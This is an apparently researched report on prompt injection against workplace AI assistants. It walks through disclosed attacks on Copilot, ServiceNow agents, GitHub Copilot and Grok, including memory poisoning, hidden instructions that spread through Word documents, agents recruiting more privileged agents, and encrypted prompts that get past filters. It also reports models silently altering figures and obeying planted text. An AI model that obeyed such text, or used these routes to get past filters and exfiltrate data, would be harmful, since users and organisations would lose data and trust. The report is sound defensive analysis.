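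In an attack Varonis tested, one click on a link opened the genuine Copilot site and ran a prompt that the attacker had written into the link. Copilot handled the prompt as though the user had typed it, so training a model to rank users' instructions above text in documents would not help. The prompt could make Copilot search any accounts the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, then send the results to an outside server by opening web pages. In the tests, the data included an email containing a password.

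A separate weakness let a web page write to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The user received a normal-looking summary and no warning. Varonis showed that a planted note could make Copilot play down a known security flaw. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove the note. United Nations University says the only reliable remedy is for the user to review and reset the memory by hand.

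Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later. Varonis has seen no evidence of criminal use, but it says changing the memory leaves no log entry that security software would flag, so an attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A Word document that infects the next one

An injection can also persist in an organisation's own documents. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy disclosed a flaw in the Copilot feature that drafts and edits Word documents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes his test, in which Copilot wrote a quarterly report using a market analysis that contained hidden instructions. Copilot halved every financial figure and copied the instructions into the new report in small white text, without mentioning either change.

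Copilot found the infected file without the user choosing it, by searching her online storage for relevant material. The file was outside the folder that held the other sources. When Måløy later removed the original file and used only the infected first-quarter report as a source, Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft too. By then the instructions were in a document the company had produced, which made their origin much harder to trace. The instructions spread only when someone used Copilot to draft or edit a document.

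Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. It first blocked the original wording and later moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says the full attack worked the next day with modified instructions on GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's low failure rates, because one success by a persistent researcher is little evidence of how often attacks succeed. This type of attack still worked when Måløy published, 144 days after his report to Microsoft. He reported no criminal use.

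### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT support and other internal requests. Agents in its Now Assist product can find one another and share work. In 2025 AppOmni, a business software security company, found that an attacker could exploit this cooperation. An agent with few permissions could recruit one with more, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*.

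An attacker can hide instructions in a support ticket. An agent that can only sort tickets reads the instructions and asks a second agent, which can open confidential records, to carry them out. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, and it is the confused deputy problem with an extra step. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could copy out corporate data, change records and gain higher privileges. AppOmni says the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on.

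Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief researcher for this kind of software, said the cause was "expected behavior" under certain default settings rather than a bug in the AI. Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends having people supervise the agents, disabling the option that lets agents override that supervision, and separating agents that have different duties. Costello was describing a weakness he discovered himself, not a known crime. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product to block such attacks on ServiceNow agents in the same month that the press reported the flaw (AppOmni, 2025).

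### A coding agent that ran an attacker's code

GitHub Copilot helps programmers write and change software, and is separate from the Copilot in Word and Outlook. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let attackers run code on a programmer's computer by planting text for GitHub Copilot to read. The text could be in the program's existing code, a web page, or an issue, which is a bug report or request that strangers can often submit. A programmer who asked the agent to fix a reported bug might therefore let the person who reported it run code on her computer.

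Brodt and colleagues classify the flaw as a bypass of the agent's controls that persisted without the agent retrieving the planted text again. They do not record GitHub's response or say whether criminals used the flaw.

Brodt and colleagues classify running code as the most serious outcome because it can start an ordinary break-in. In one demonstration, a web page led the coding agent Devin to install conventional remote-control malware. Once the malware is running, removing the planted text does not stop it. Seven of the 21 attacks that Brodt and colleagues studied from 2025 and January 2026 involved coding agents. They attribute this to the agents' ability to run code and access to sensitive credentials.

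### The cases as stages of an intrusion

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages at which they might stop it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to prompt injection, and call the planted text promptware because it can behave like malware. Their chain has seven stages:

1. *Initial access:* planted text enters the model's input.
2. *Privilege escalation:* the text gets the model past a restriction. They call this stage jailbreaking, even though the user may be the victim.
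3. *Reconnaissance:* the text makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. *Persistence:* the instructions survive beyond the current session.
5. *Command and control:* the attacker sends new instructions.
6. *Lateral movement:* the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. *Actions on objective:* the model does the harm, such as sending out data.

An attack can skip stages. In a study of 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026, 22 went through at least four stages and none went through more than five. None of the three attacks from 2023 went through more than three. But most of the 36 were demonstrations, so the increase in stages may partly reflect what researchers set out to prove.

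The table compares six of the cases. It omits two stages, reconnaissance and command and control, which played little part in these cases. Brodt and colleagues classified EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the GitHub Copilot flaw. The classifications in the other rows use the same stages and are based on the published accounts.

| Case | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Persistence | Lateral movement | Action |
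|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Outside email mixed with internal files | Email stays in the mailbox | None | Data sent out |
| ZombieAgent | Email or file | Control bypassed | Assistant's memory | Copies itself to others | Data sent out |
| CoSnitch | Link or web page | Prompt runs without confirmation | Assistant's memory | None shown | Data sent out, answers altered |
| Copilot in Word | Document | Commands posing as drafting requirements | Copied into new documents | Later drafts | Figures altered |
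| ServiceNow | Text an agent reads | Protection features ineffective | None reported | More powerful agents | Data copied, records changed |
| GitHub Copilot | Code, issue or web page | Control bypassed | Survives without retrieval | None | Attacker's code runs |

### Where a sandbox or narrower permissions would have helped

Brodt and colleagues place sandboxing at the final stage, because it limits what a misdirected agent can do after the earlier stages have succeeded. They place least privilege at the lateral movement stage. It gives an agent only the tools it needs for the current step. The cases suggest that narrower permissions can also work earlier. The next table shows the stage at which each protection might have stopped the attack, assuming the protection had no gaps.

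| Case | Sandbox with strict network rules | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Action: blocks the image request, if no approved service forwards it | Initial access: keeps outside email away from internal files |
| ZombieAgent | Action: blocks the attacker's addresses | Persistence: no saving to memory after reading outside text |
| CoSnitch | Action: blocks requests to unknown sites | Initial access: no automatic running of prompts from links |
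| Copilot in Word | No effect | Initial access: uses only files the user has chosen |
| ServiceNow | Little effect, since the agents use approved tools | Lateral movement: agents cannot call more powerful ones |
| GitHub Copilot | Action: keeps the code away from the programmer's files and credentials | Privilege escalation: outside software must approve each command |

A sandbox would have helped most with the GitHub Copilot flaw, because the harm came from running code. In the three data thefts, strict network rules would have helped more than isolating programs. Even those rules could fail, as Microsoft's did, if an approved service forwarded requests to other addresses. Network rules would not have stopped the ServiceNow agents from changing a record or Copilot in Word from halving a figure, because neither action required an outside connection.

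Narrower permissions would have taken effect earlier in most cases, but they would also have made the tools less useful. If Copilot in Word used only files the user had chosen, she would have to find the sources herself, and she might still choose the infected one. An assistant that couldn't save anything after reading outside text would lose useful details along with harmful ones. Brodt and colleagues similarly conclude that every defence on their list that prevents a stage of an attack outright also makes the system significantly less useful.

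Running the model on the company's own server would not by itself have stopped any of these attacks. An in-house assistant that displays images from the web could leak data through them, much as happened in EchoLeak, unless its developers had blocked that route.

### What the vendor relationship changed

Approval and a business contract did not prevent these flaws. Customers who reviewed the products carefully before purchase might have noticed ServiceNow's default settings, which they could inspect. They would have been much less likely to discover that a Teams service on an approved list could forward data to strangers, because Microsoft's own engineers had missed it and customers generally can't examine a vendor's internal software.

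The customers had a vendor that could receive a report and fix the service for all of them at once. The EchoLeak fix required no work from customers. A company that builds its own assistant has to notice the flaw, write the fix and install it. It also has to follow announcements about any components it has used from elsewhere.

This benefit comes more from the vendor's central control of the service than from the contract, since Microsoft also patched CoSnitch in a consumer product. A contract mainly adds administrative settings and logs, which can help a customer limit an assistant's access or investigate after an advisory. Repairs can also be slow or incomplete. Customers were exposed to EchoLeak for about four months after Microsoft received the report, and the public advisory came only after the fix. The Word flaw remained after two attempted fixes, and The Hacker News found no public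 advisory for it, so an administrator who relied on official notices would not have known to warn staff.

### Frequency and undisclosed flaws

None of these reports measures how often such attacks occur or succeed. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, but nobody has published how many emails like the one in EchoLeak reached them, or how many of those would have worked. A single successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible, but not how hard it was to find. Finding it could have taken a skilled team months or an attacker an afternoon.

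The number of disclosed flaws does not show which product is safest. Microsoft's assistants appear often in these cases partly because many companies use them, which attracts researchers. A vendor that welcomes reports and publishes advisories will also seem to have more flaws than one that fixes them quietly. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to look for alarming examples and little reason to publish failed attempts.

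The statements that no criminal use is known also deserve some caution. They mean only that the vendor or the researchers saw no signs of an attack. Several of these attacks were designed to leave few signs, and a criminal who found such a flaw first would have good reason to keep it secret.

Assistants that companies build for themselves hardly appear in the public record. Outside researchers can license Copilot and test it, but they can't normally get access to a manufacturer's private purchasing assistant. If that assistant has no published flaws, this is most likely because nobody outside the company has looked for them.

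## Field counts: how often prompt injection is seen in actual use

In August 2026, security practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk in applications built on language models, for the third year running. It would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. Both findings come from the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026), a ranking for developers by a non-profit software security foundation. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

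That may be right, but a low count could also mean that few people attack, that victims don't notice, or that they notice and don't report it.

### How OWASP compiled the list

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners. Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects the vote.

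Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the reverse case for misinformation, meaning wrong answers that people or software act on. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

Several things make OWASP's explanation for prompt injection less convincing. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not criminals have used them, so a flaw like EchoLeak can have an entry without any known victim. Defensive work includes looking for such flaws, so it may add entries as well as prevent attacks. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet Coker reports that the vote and the incidents matched closely for that risk. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, which would normally lead to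 more incidents.

The sorting may also have hidden some cases. An injection can cause a leak or a wrong answer, and a classifier that sorted cases by result would have counted it under one of those risks rather than as an injection.

### From planted text to harm

Published counts often run together four different events. In the purchasing example, they would be:

1. *Planted:* a supplier puts hidden instructions in its offer.
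2. *Read:* the buyer gives the offer to an assistant, and the hidden text reaches the model.
3. *Obeyed:* the model does what the text asks.
4. *Harm:* the software permits the action, or the buyer relies on the rigged comparison.

A planted text may never reach a model, but one on a popular web page may reach thousands. The number of planted texts therefore doesn't set even an upper limit on the number of harmful incidents.

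News reports sometimes treat the discovery of planted text as evidence that agents obeyed it. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* said that public pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents. Google had searched stored copies of web pages for planted text but had not observed any agent obeying it.

### What scans of the web found

Google searched for familiar attack phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It then used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and researchers checked the results by hand. Most matches were in articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these attempts were crude, and Google concluded that attackers were not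 yet using the more advanced published techniques at scale.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, then grouped similar matches for review. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. An assistant that read 10,000 random pages a month would come across one of these pages about once a year.

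The share of these that is malicious depends heavily on the definition. The researchers added cases from two other search services, for a total of 15,387. They classed 8,894 as attempts at disruption, but most of those were instructions to produce meaningless output, such as random numbers. Site owners had written most of the planted text, often to deter programs that copy their content. Only 13 cases, on ten pages, were attempts to extract data, and nine of those were aimed only at the model's system instructions. Even if all ten pages had been in the main archive, the same assistant would come across one about every thousand years.

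That figure is far too reassuring to use as a forecast. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages, and pages that show their hidden text only to AI agents. Office staff also don't read pages at random, and planted text was rarer on the most popular sites but relatively common on some shopping and job sites.

### GitHub and job applications

Most text planted on the open web isn't meant for any particular company's assistant, but on GitHub, strangers can post bug reports that a project's own AI agents will read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents, used two models to classify it, and checked every remaining case by hand.

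The researchers found 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI systems. About two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents, and most of the rest were limits on agents or instructions on how they should write. Only 43, or one for every 3.3 million items searched, were attacks, which the researchers define as attempts to turn another party's agent against that party's interests.

Some of the attackers had clearly studied their targets. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automated checks, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. One attack was hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool. It told the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place where it could leak. An average over millions of items is a poor guide to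 the risk for a project that an attacker has studied this closely.

The researchers also tried a phrase search like the one used on the web. It produced 123 candidates from one month of GitHub activity, of which 116 were false alarms. However, their own method would miss an attack that isn't hidden. They also work for Radware, the security company that disclosed ZombieAgent.

Job applicants have a more obvious motive for prompt injection than most website owners. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One detector looked for tiny or camouflaged text and used a model to judge whether it was an attempt at manipulation. Another compared what a person would see on the page with the text that software extracts from it.

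About 1% of the résumés contained what Zhang and colleagues call hidden prompt injection, but more than 90% of these had invisible lists of skills or made-up experience, with no instructions. This is closer to the old trick of stuffing a document with keywords than to prompt injection as defined here. Some of the résumés came from a collection spanning six and a half years, so some of the hidden keywords may have been meant for older software. HireEZ has built both detectors into its products, which gives it an interest in a broad definition.

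Fewer than one résumé in 1,000 therefore contained hidden *instructions*. The earlier example assumed that one outside text in 1,000 was hostile. That is roughly the upper limit for résumés, but about 3,300 times the rate of attacks on GitHub. The résumé figure is probably the better guide for a purchasing department, because suppliers, like applicants, gain directly if the reader favours them.

### Two court filings

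404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reported that Matthew Elliott scattered white 3-point text throughout his filings in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, the Connecticut case mentioned earlier. The text sought agreement from any AI reviewer and told it to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake to correct in his favour. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader caught it because he was reading on paper and noticed odd white space. They believe his order of 6 August is the first US decision to punish an injection aimed at a court.

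The court did not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not mislead a model there. Smith points out that the other side's lawyers might well have put the filing through an AI model. The OECD's international incident monitor still lists the case, under the title *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so counting the monitor's entries as successful attacks will give the wrong number.

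In Brazil, the planted text did reach an AI system, which blocked it. The text asked for a superficial response to the petition and no challenge to its documents. The security expert Łukasz Nowatowski says in a Rzeczpospolita interview, *Prawnicy muszą uważać przy korzystanu z narzędzi AI na tzw. prompt injection*, that the court fined two lawyers the equivalent of about $16,000. The lawyers deny planting the text.

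Neither case gives any idea how many similar filings nobody has caught.

### How often models obey planted text

Two of the scans also tested how models respond to the planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for commercial ones, a difference that matters to a company planning to run a small model itself. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it.

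Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the hidden comments first, no model carried out any of the attacks.

Converting a page to plain text does not remove its hidden text. In the web study, models followed injected instructions most often when they received plain text (3.9%, compared with 1.1% for the page's original code), because the conversion kept the hidden words but removed the signs that they were hidden. But both studies were laboratory replays, and the only task in the web study was to write a summary.

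The table shows which events each source observed.

| Source | Planted | Read by a model | Obeyed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, web | Yes, but no total given | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Khodayari and colleagues, web | 12,075 in the main archive | Only in replays | 1.6% of replays | Not observed |
| Nakibly and Babo, GitHub | 43 attacks | Only in replays | 19% for one model | Not observed |
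| Zhang and colleagues, résumés | About 1%, mostly without instructions | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Connecticut filing | Yes | Not by the court | No | None known |
| Brazilian filing | Yes | Yes | No, blocked | None known |
| OWASP, incident records | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Some records |

### Which explanation fits the counts

For public text, the simplest explanation for the low number of incidents is that there have been few serious attacks. Google's scan and the two academic scans support this explanation. So does David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who says in ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that planting false memories in assistants is still mainly something researchers demonstrate.

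The replays give some support to OWASP's explanation, since most models ignored most of the planted text. But much of that text was crude, so the replays are weak evidence of how well defences would hold against a capable attacker. If defences are keeping the count low, security teams should have records of many serious attempts they blocked. A database of successful attacks and published flaws leaves out those attempts, so Invicti goes too far in saying that low counts mean the defences are working.

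Some attacks may also go undetected, especially inside companies. Kasabji notes that an attack through ordinary content may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to find. Nowatowski adds that an agent may copy or overwrite files without anyone looking for the cause until data leaks. He also says attacks can be hard to tell from ordinary model errors, so the incident record may list some injections as misinformation.

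Under-reporting is the hardest explanation to test, because outsiders can't count injections that companies investigate privately. The scans don't help, because they didn't cover private email or internal documents, where the attacks in the case reports took place. We therefore can't tell from public records whether attacks on workplace assistants are rare or people rarely check for them. OWASP's main advice, like NIST's, is to limit what a misled model can do, and it applies in either case.

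### What a rate of harm would require

Calculating a rate requires counting both the harmful incidents and the occasions on which one could have happened. Six incidents in a million assistant sessions would be a very different problem from six in a billion, but a database would have six entries in either case.

To count incidents, a company would need to log every outside text the assistant read in each session and its source, each tool call, whether the software allowed it, and what changed as a result. Even then, the order of events wouldn't prove that a supplier's offer caused the assistant to send an email. Investigators could rerun the session several times with the suspicious passage in the offer and several times without it. If the assistant sent the email only when the passage was there, the passage was probably the cause. These logs would also contain confidential documents, so the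 company would need to protect them.

Someone would then have to collect the results from many companies, including those with nothing to report. Voluntary reporting would have the same bias as counts of disclosed flaws, which make the most open vendors look the least safe. Mandatory reporting would need to cover harmful incidents, blocked attempts and the total number of sessions, each defined the same way for every company. Counts of blocked attempts would allow a proper test of OWASP's explanation.

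Who could supply the logs depends on whose system or account the employee uses. A company that runs its own assistant can record everything, if it builds the logging. The vendor of a contracted service holds part of the record, and the contract determines how much the customer can see. If a buyer pastes an offer into a personal chatbot account, her employer has no log of the session, and the vendor may not know that she was at work.

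## Unapproved public services: surveys, usage records and incidents

A buyer who pastes three offers and an old contract into a personal chatbot account takes two risks. One is disclosure, which can happen without an attacker because the provider has a copy of the contract as soon as she sends it. The other is hijacking, in which hidden text in an offer misdirects the chatbot. Most figures on unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, concern disclosure and provide little evidence about hijacking.

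OWASP lists prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information as separate risks. According to Coker, disclosure came second in its 2026 ranking, behind prompt injection, for the second year running. The categories overlap because an injection can make a tool disclose data, but training a model to resist injections does not stop the buyer from pasting in a contract.

### What unapproved use changes

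The table sets out how unapproved use affects each risk.

| Feature of unapproved use | Disclosure | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Employer doesn't know the retention and training terms | Provider may keep the data for a long time or train on it | Little effect, unless an injection can read saved chats |
| Staff use personal accounts | Employer can't delete the data, even after someone leaves | Employer can't require safer settings |
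| Staff connect their own mail or files | Provider may receive far more than one document | Injection may reach everything in those accounts |
| Employer has no logs | Nobody can list what staff disclosed | Nobody can investigate an attack, or may even notice one |
| Employer doesn't control network destinations | Little effect, since the data has already left | Injection may send data wherever the provider's software allows |
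| Employer doesn't control fixes | Little effect | Employer can't press for a repair or turn off the faulty feature |

An employer can block a chatbot's website on its own network. But if the provider's servers open web addresses for the chatbot, those requests don't cross the employer's network, so the employer's firewall can't stop them.

### Consumer and business terms

Microsoft's Copilot products show the difference a contract makes. Microsoft 365 Copilot comes with Microsoft's commitment on model training, audit logs, and administrator settings. With Copilot Personal, the consumer version, the user decides which accounts to connect. Varonis found that once a user had connected Gmail, Copilot could read whole messages, including password reset links. If the user forwards work email to that Gmail account, her employer cannot see that Copilot is connected to it.

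OpenAI draws a similar line: administrators control the connected apps in company-managed ChatGPT workspaces, while people with personal accounts make those choices themselves.

Whether a provider trains its models on users' data is harder to judge from outside. Some providers let users opt out, as OpenAI did when it added a setting to ChatGPT in April 2023. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) is therefore too sweeping in its claim that providers were using data from free personal subscriptions to train public models. But an employer can't check whether a user has opted out. Nor can it check how long a chat is kept, which can depend on the plan, the user's settings and whether the user deletes it. A contract lets the organisation settle the terms for training and retention once for all its staff, and gives it someone to complain to if the provider breaks them.

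### What usage records count

Usage records are better evidence than staff surveys, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. Netskope, a security company that filters and monitors its customers' internet traffic, published anonymised records for October 2024 to October 2025 in its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026. Over that period, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. At the end of the period, 9% used both, so about 38% used only personal accounts.

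This looks like a large improvement, but the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. If the percentages hold for that organisation, the number of people with personal accounts still grew by about 80%:

3 × 47% ÷ 78% ≈ 1.8

Netskope also counted cases in which staff sent data to an AI tool against their organisation's rules. The average organisation had 223 a month, twice as many as a year earlier, and the top quarter of organisations averaged 2,100. Source code made up 42% of the violations, regulated data such as health or financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. These figures aren't limited to unapproved tools, since staff can break the same rules in an approved one.

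Meanwhile, prompts grew sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope suspects that many violations went undetected, because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI tools. That is a good reason to think the total is too low, but it doesn't explain the fall unless most of the growth was in organisations without such rules. Staff may also have become more careful, or used AI for more tasks that involved nothing sensitive. Netskope chose the more alarming explanation, and it sells the controls it recommends.

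Akamai's figures come from LayerX, a security company it recently acquired. LayerX found that 47% of AI conversations at its customers took place under personal identities. The match with Netskope's 47% is a coincidence, because Netskope counted people and LayerX counted conversations. Heavy users weigh much more in LayerX's figure, since the top 5% had at least 144 conversations each, compared with an average of 36.

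A work email address doesn't guarantee a business contract either. Akamai reports that 14.4% of conversations took place under a corporate address but on a personal subscription. Its text gives this as a share of all conversations, but its chart gives it as a share of those under corporate addresses. If the chart is right, these were about 7.6% of all conversations (0.144 × 52.9%), and about 55% of all conversations took place outside a business licence.

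More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations took place under personal identities, compared with 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot and 2% for Gemini Enterprise. The difference is unsurprising because people can open a ChatGPT account themselves, while organisations buy the other two products.

Neither company's figures directly measure the rate of unapproved work use. Some employers allow personal accounts, and the counts may include personal use, such as an employee asking for a recipe at lunch. But use could be higher at other organisations, because those that pay for monitoring may control AI more tightly than most.

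### IBM's survey of breached organisations

For IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results (IBM, 2026).

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports from the study that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%. More than two thirds of the organisations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI. Every organisation in the sample had been breached, so the 43% figure does not measure how likely unapproved AI use is to lead to a breach. Estimating that would require comparing these organisations with similar ones that had no breach.

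"Involving" is also a weaker claim than "caused by". If close to half of AI users have personal accounts, as Netskope found, many breached organisations will have shadow AI even where it did no harm. Greater awareness could also explain some of the increase, since investigators who start looking for AI use will find more of it.

The study also has some evidence on hijacking, as more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from a prompt injection attack at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

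That average is weak evidence. A fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations, and prompt injection affected only some of them, so a few expensive cases could have raised the figure considerably. It also doesn't show how often attacks happen. IBM describes these as attacks on an *organisation's* AI models or applications, so the figure is a poor estimate of what an attack costs when an employee opened the chatbot account herself. The article also advertises IBM's data security products.

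### Samsung and the US cyber agency

Individual cases show that disclosure happens in the course of ordinary work. Press reports in 2023 said that Samsung engineers had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT while looking for help with their work, and that the company then restricted such tools. Vendors still use the case in their advertising. A press release titled *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* makes the untestable claim that one company's product would have stopped the Samsung leak and every other documented shadow AI incident.

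In a more recent case, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Senator Grassley (2026) cited the report in a letter to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026. The files were not classified, but some were marked "for official use only", according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reportedly held an internal review.

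CISA blocked ChatGPT for its staff, but told Coyer of Bloomberg Government that Gottumukkala was using it under a temporary exception. Reports often treat the case as shadow AI, which isn't quite right because he had permission to use the tool. That permission didn't necessarily cover uploading those documents.

The uploads triggered automatic security warnings, so the government had some record of them. It would probably have had none if he had used his own laptop at home. No attacker was involved, and a sandbox around the model would have made no difference. Any harm depends on what OpenAI kept and who could see it, which the agency couldn't determine by examining its own systems.

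### Reprompt: one vendor, two versions of Copilot

In January, Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) disclosed a hijacking attack of the same name that affected Microsoft's consumer product, Copilot Personal, but not its business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Like CoSnitch, the attack began when the victim clicked a genuine Copilot link that contained the attacker's prompt. Microsoft's safeguard against sending private data to outside addresses covered only the first request, so later requests could send the data out. The attacker's server then replied with new instructions based on what Copilot had already revealed.

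The exchange could continue after the victim closed the chat, because her session was still valid. According to Varonis, an attacker could ask for things such as her location, a summary of her last conversation and the files she had opened that day. The attack didn't require her to have connected any other account. Software that inspected only the original link would have missed most of the attack, since the later instructions came from the server.

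The flaw was reported to Microsoft in August 2025, about five months before the fix, according to The Next Web (2026). BeyondMachines' *Reprompt* (2026), a secondary account, says Microsoft fixed it on 13 January and that nobody had detected criminal use. It says the business version was unaffected because of audit records, organisation-wide rules against data loss, and restrictions set by administrators.

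This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Audit records help investigators afterwards but don't stop data from leaving. Data-loss rules might stop it if they recognised the data, and an administrator might have disabled the feature that the attack needed. But Varonis, which discovered the flaw, says only that business customers were unaffected and doesn't credit any of these controls.

SearchLeak, a flaw that Varonis disclosed in June 2026, is a good reason to doubt that business controls generally defeat this kind of attack. Like Reprompt, it began with a prompt inside a genuine Microsoft link, but it worked against the business version of Copilot. Varonis considers it more dangerous to organisations than Reprompt because the business version can open any company data its user can. Reprompt may have failed there simply because the two versions of Copilot processed links differently when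 Varonis tested it.

Buying the business version also protects only the staff who use it. Copilot Personal comes with Windows and the Edge browser, according to BeyondMachines, so an employee could have had both versions on the same computer.

### The Grok flaw

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page, together with what Grok needs to decrypt them. When a user asks for a summary of the page, Grok decrypts the instructions by running code in its own sandbox. It then follows them, writing private details into a web address and opening that address.

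SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains why the filters failed. They classify text without running any code, so they pass encrypted text as harmless. Grok's own tool then returns the decrypted instructions as output, which the model gives more weight than the same words on a web page. The sandbox might have contained the code, but nothing checked the sandbox's output, and a separate browsing tool sent the data.

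Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that about 40% of 20 attack attempts on the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to just over 60%. Most failures happened because Grok decrypted the prompt incorrectly, not because it detected the attack, so a more capable model might be easier to attack in this way.

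Adversa AI notified xAI on 3 June. According to Xakep, xAI accepted and confirmed the report but did not answer follow-up messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa AI (2026) could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, 77 days after its first report, and Xakep found no fix a week later.

A delay of 77 days is not unusually long. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, which affected an approved business product. But Adversa AI published its method while the attack still worked, and anyone using Grok without their employer's knowledge was unlikely to get a warning. An organisation with a contract could have asked xAI for an answer, or stopped using the product until it got one.

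Researchers had complained about xAI's handling of such reports before. Willison quotes Johann Rehberger, who also found the GitHub Copilot flaw, as saying xAI had closed all his Grok reports as "Informational". Rehberger noted that Grok's system instructions began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore write an injection that affected only one named person or people in one country.

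### How much an injection can reach

The main argument for worrying less about public chatbots is that an injection can steal little from one with no access to company systems. The Grok test largely supports this. The attack obtained the current conversation and the user's name, approximate location and subscription level. Some coverage described a larger theft. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) refers to chat history in its headline and to full histories in the article. But Xakep reports that the researchers tested only the current conversation and did not find out whether the attack could reach other chats or Grok's memory.

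If the buyer had pasted in only the three offers, an attack like this would expose the offers and a few personal details. If she had added the old contract, the attack would expose its prices too. EchoLeak could have exposed anything she was allowed to open. By that measure, an approved assistant with access to the company's mail and files can be a greater hijacking risk than an unapproved chatbot, even though its terms make it the better choice for limiting disclosure.

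Even so, the current conversation may contain exactly what a competitor wants, because people paste in what matters to their work. The Reprompt attack obtained more than one conversation without any connected accounts. Staff can also connect their own mailboxes and storage, as in the CoSnitch attack, which gives the chatbot access to more data. Even without connections, hidden text in an offer can rig a comparison.

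### Blocking and its side effects

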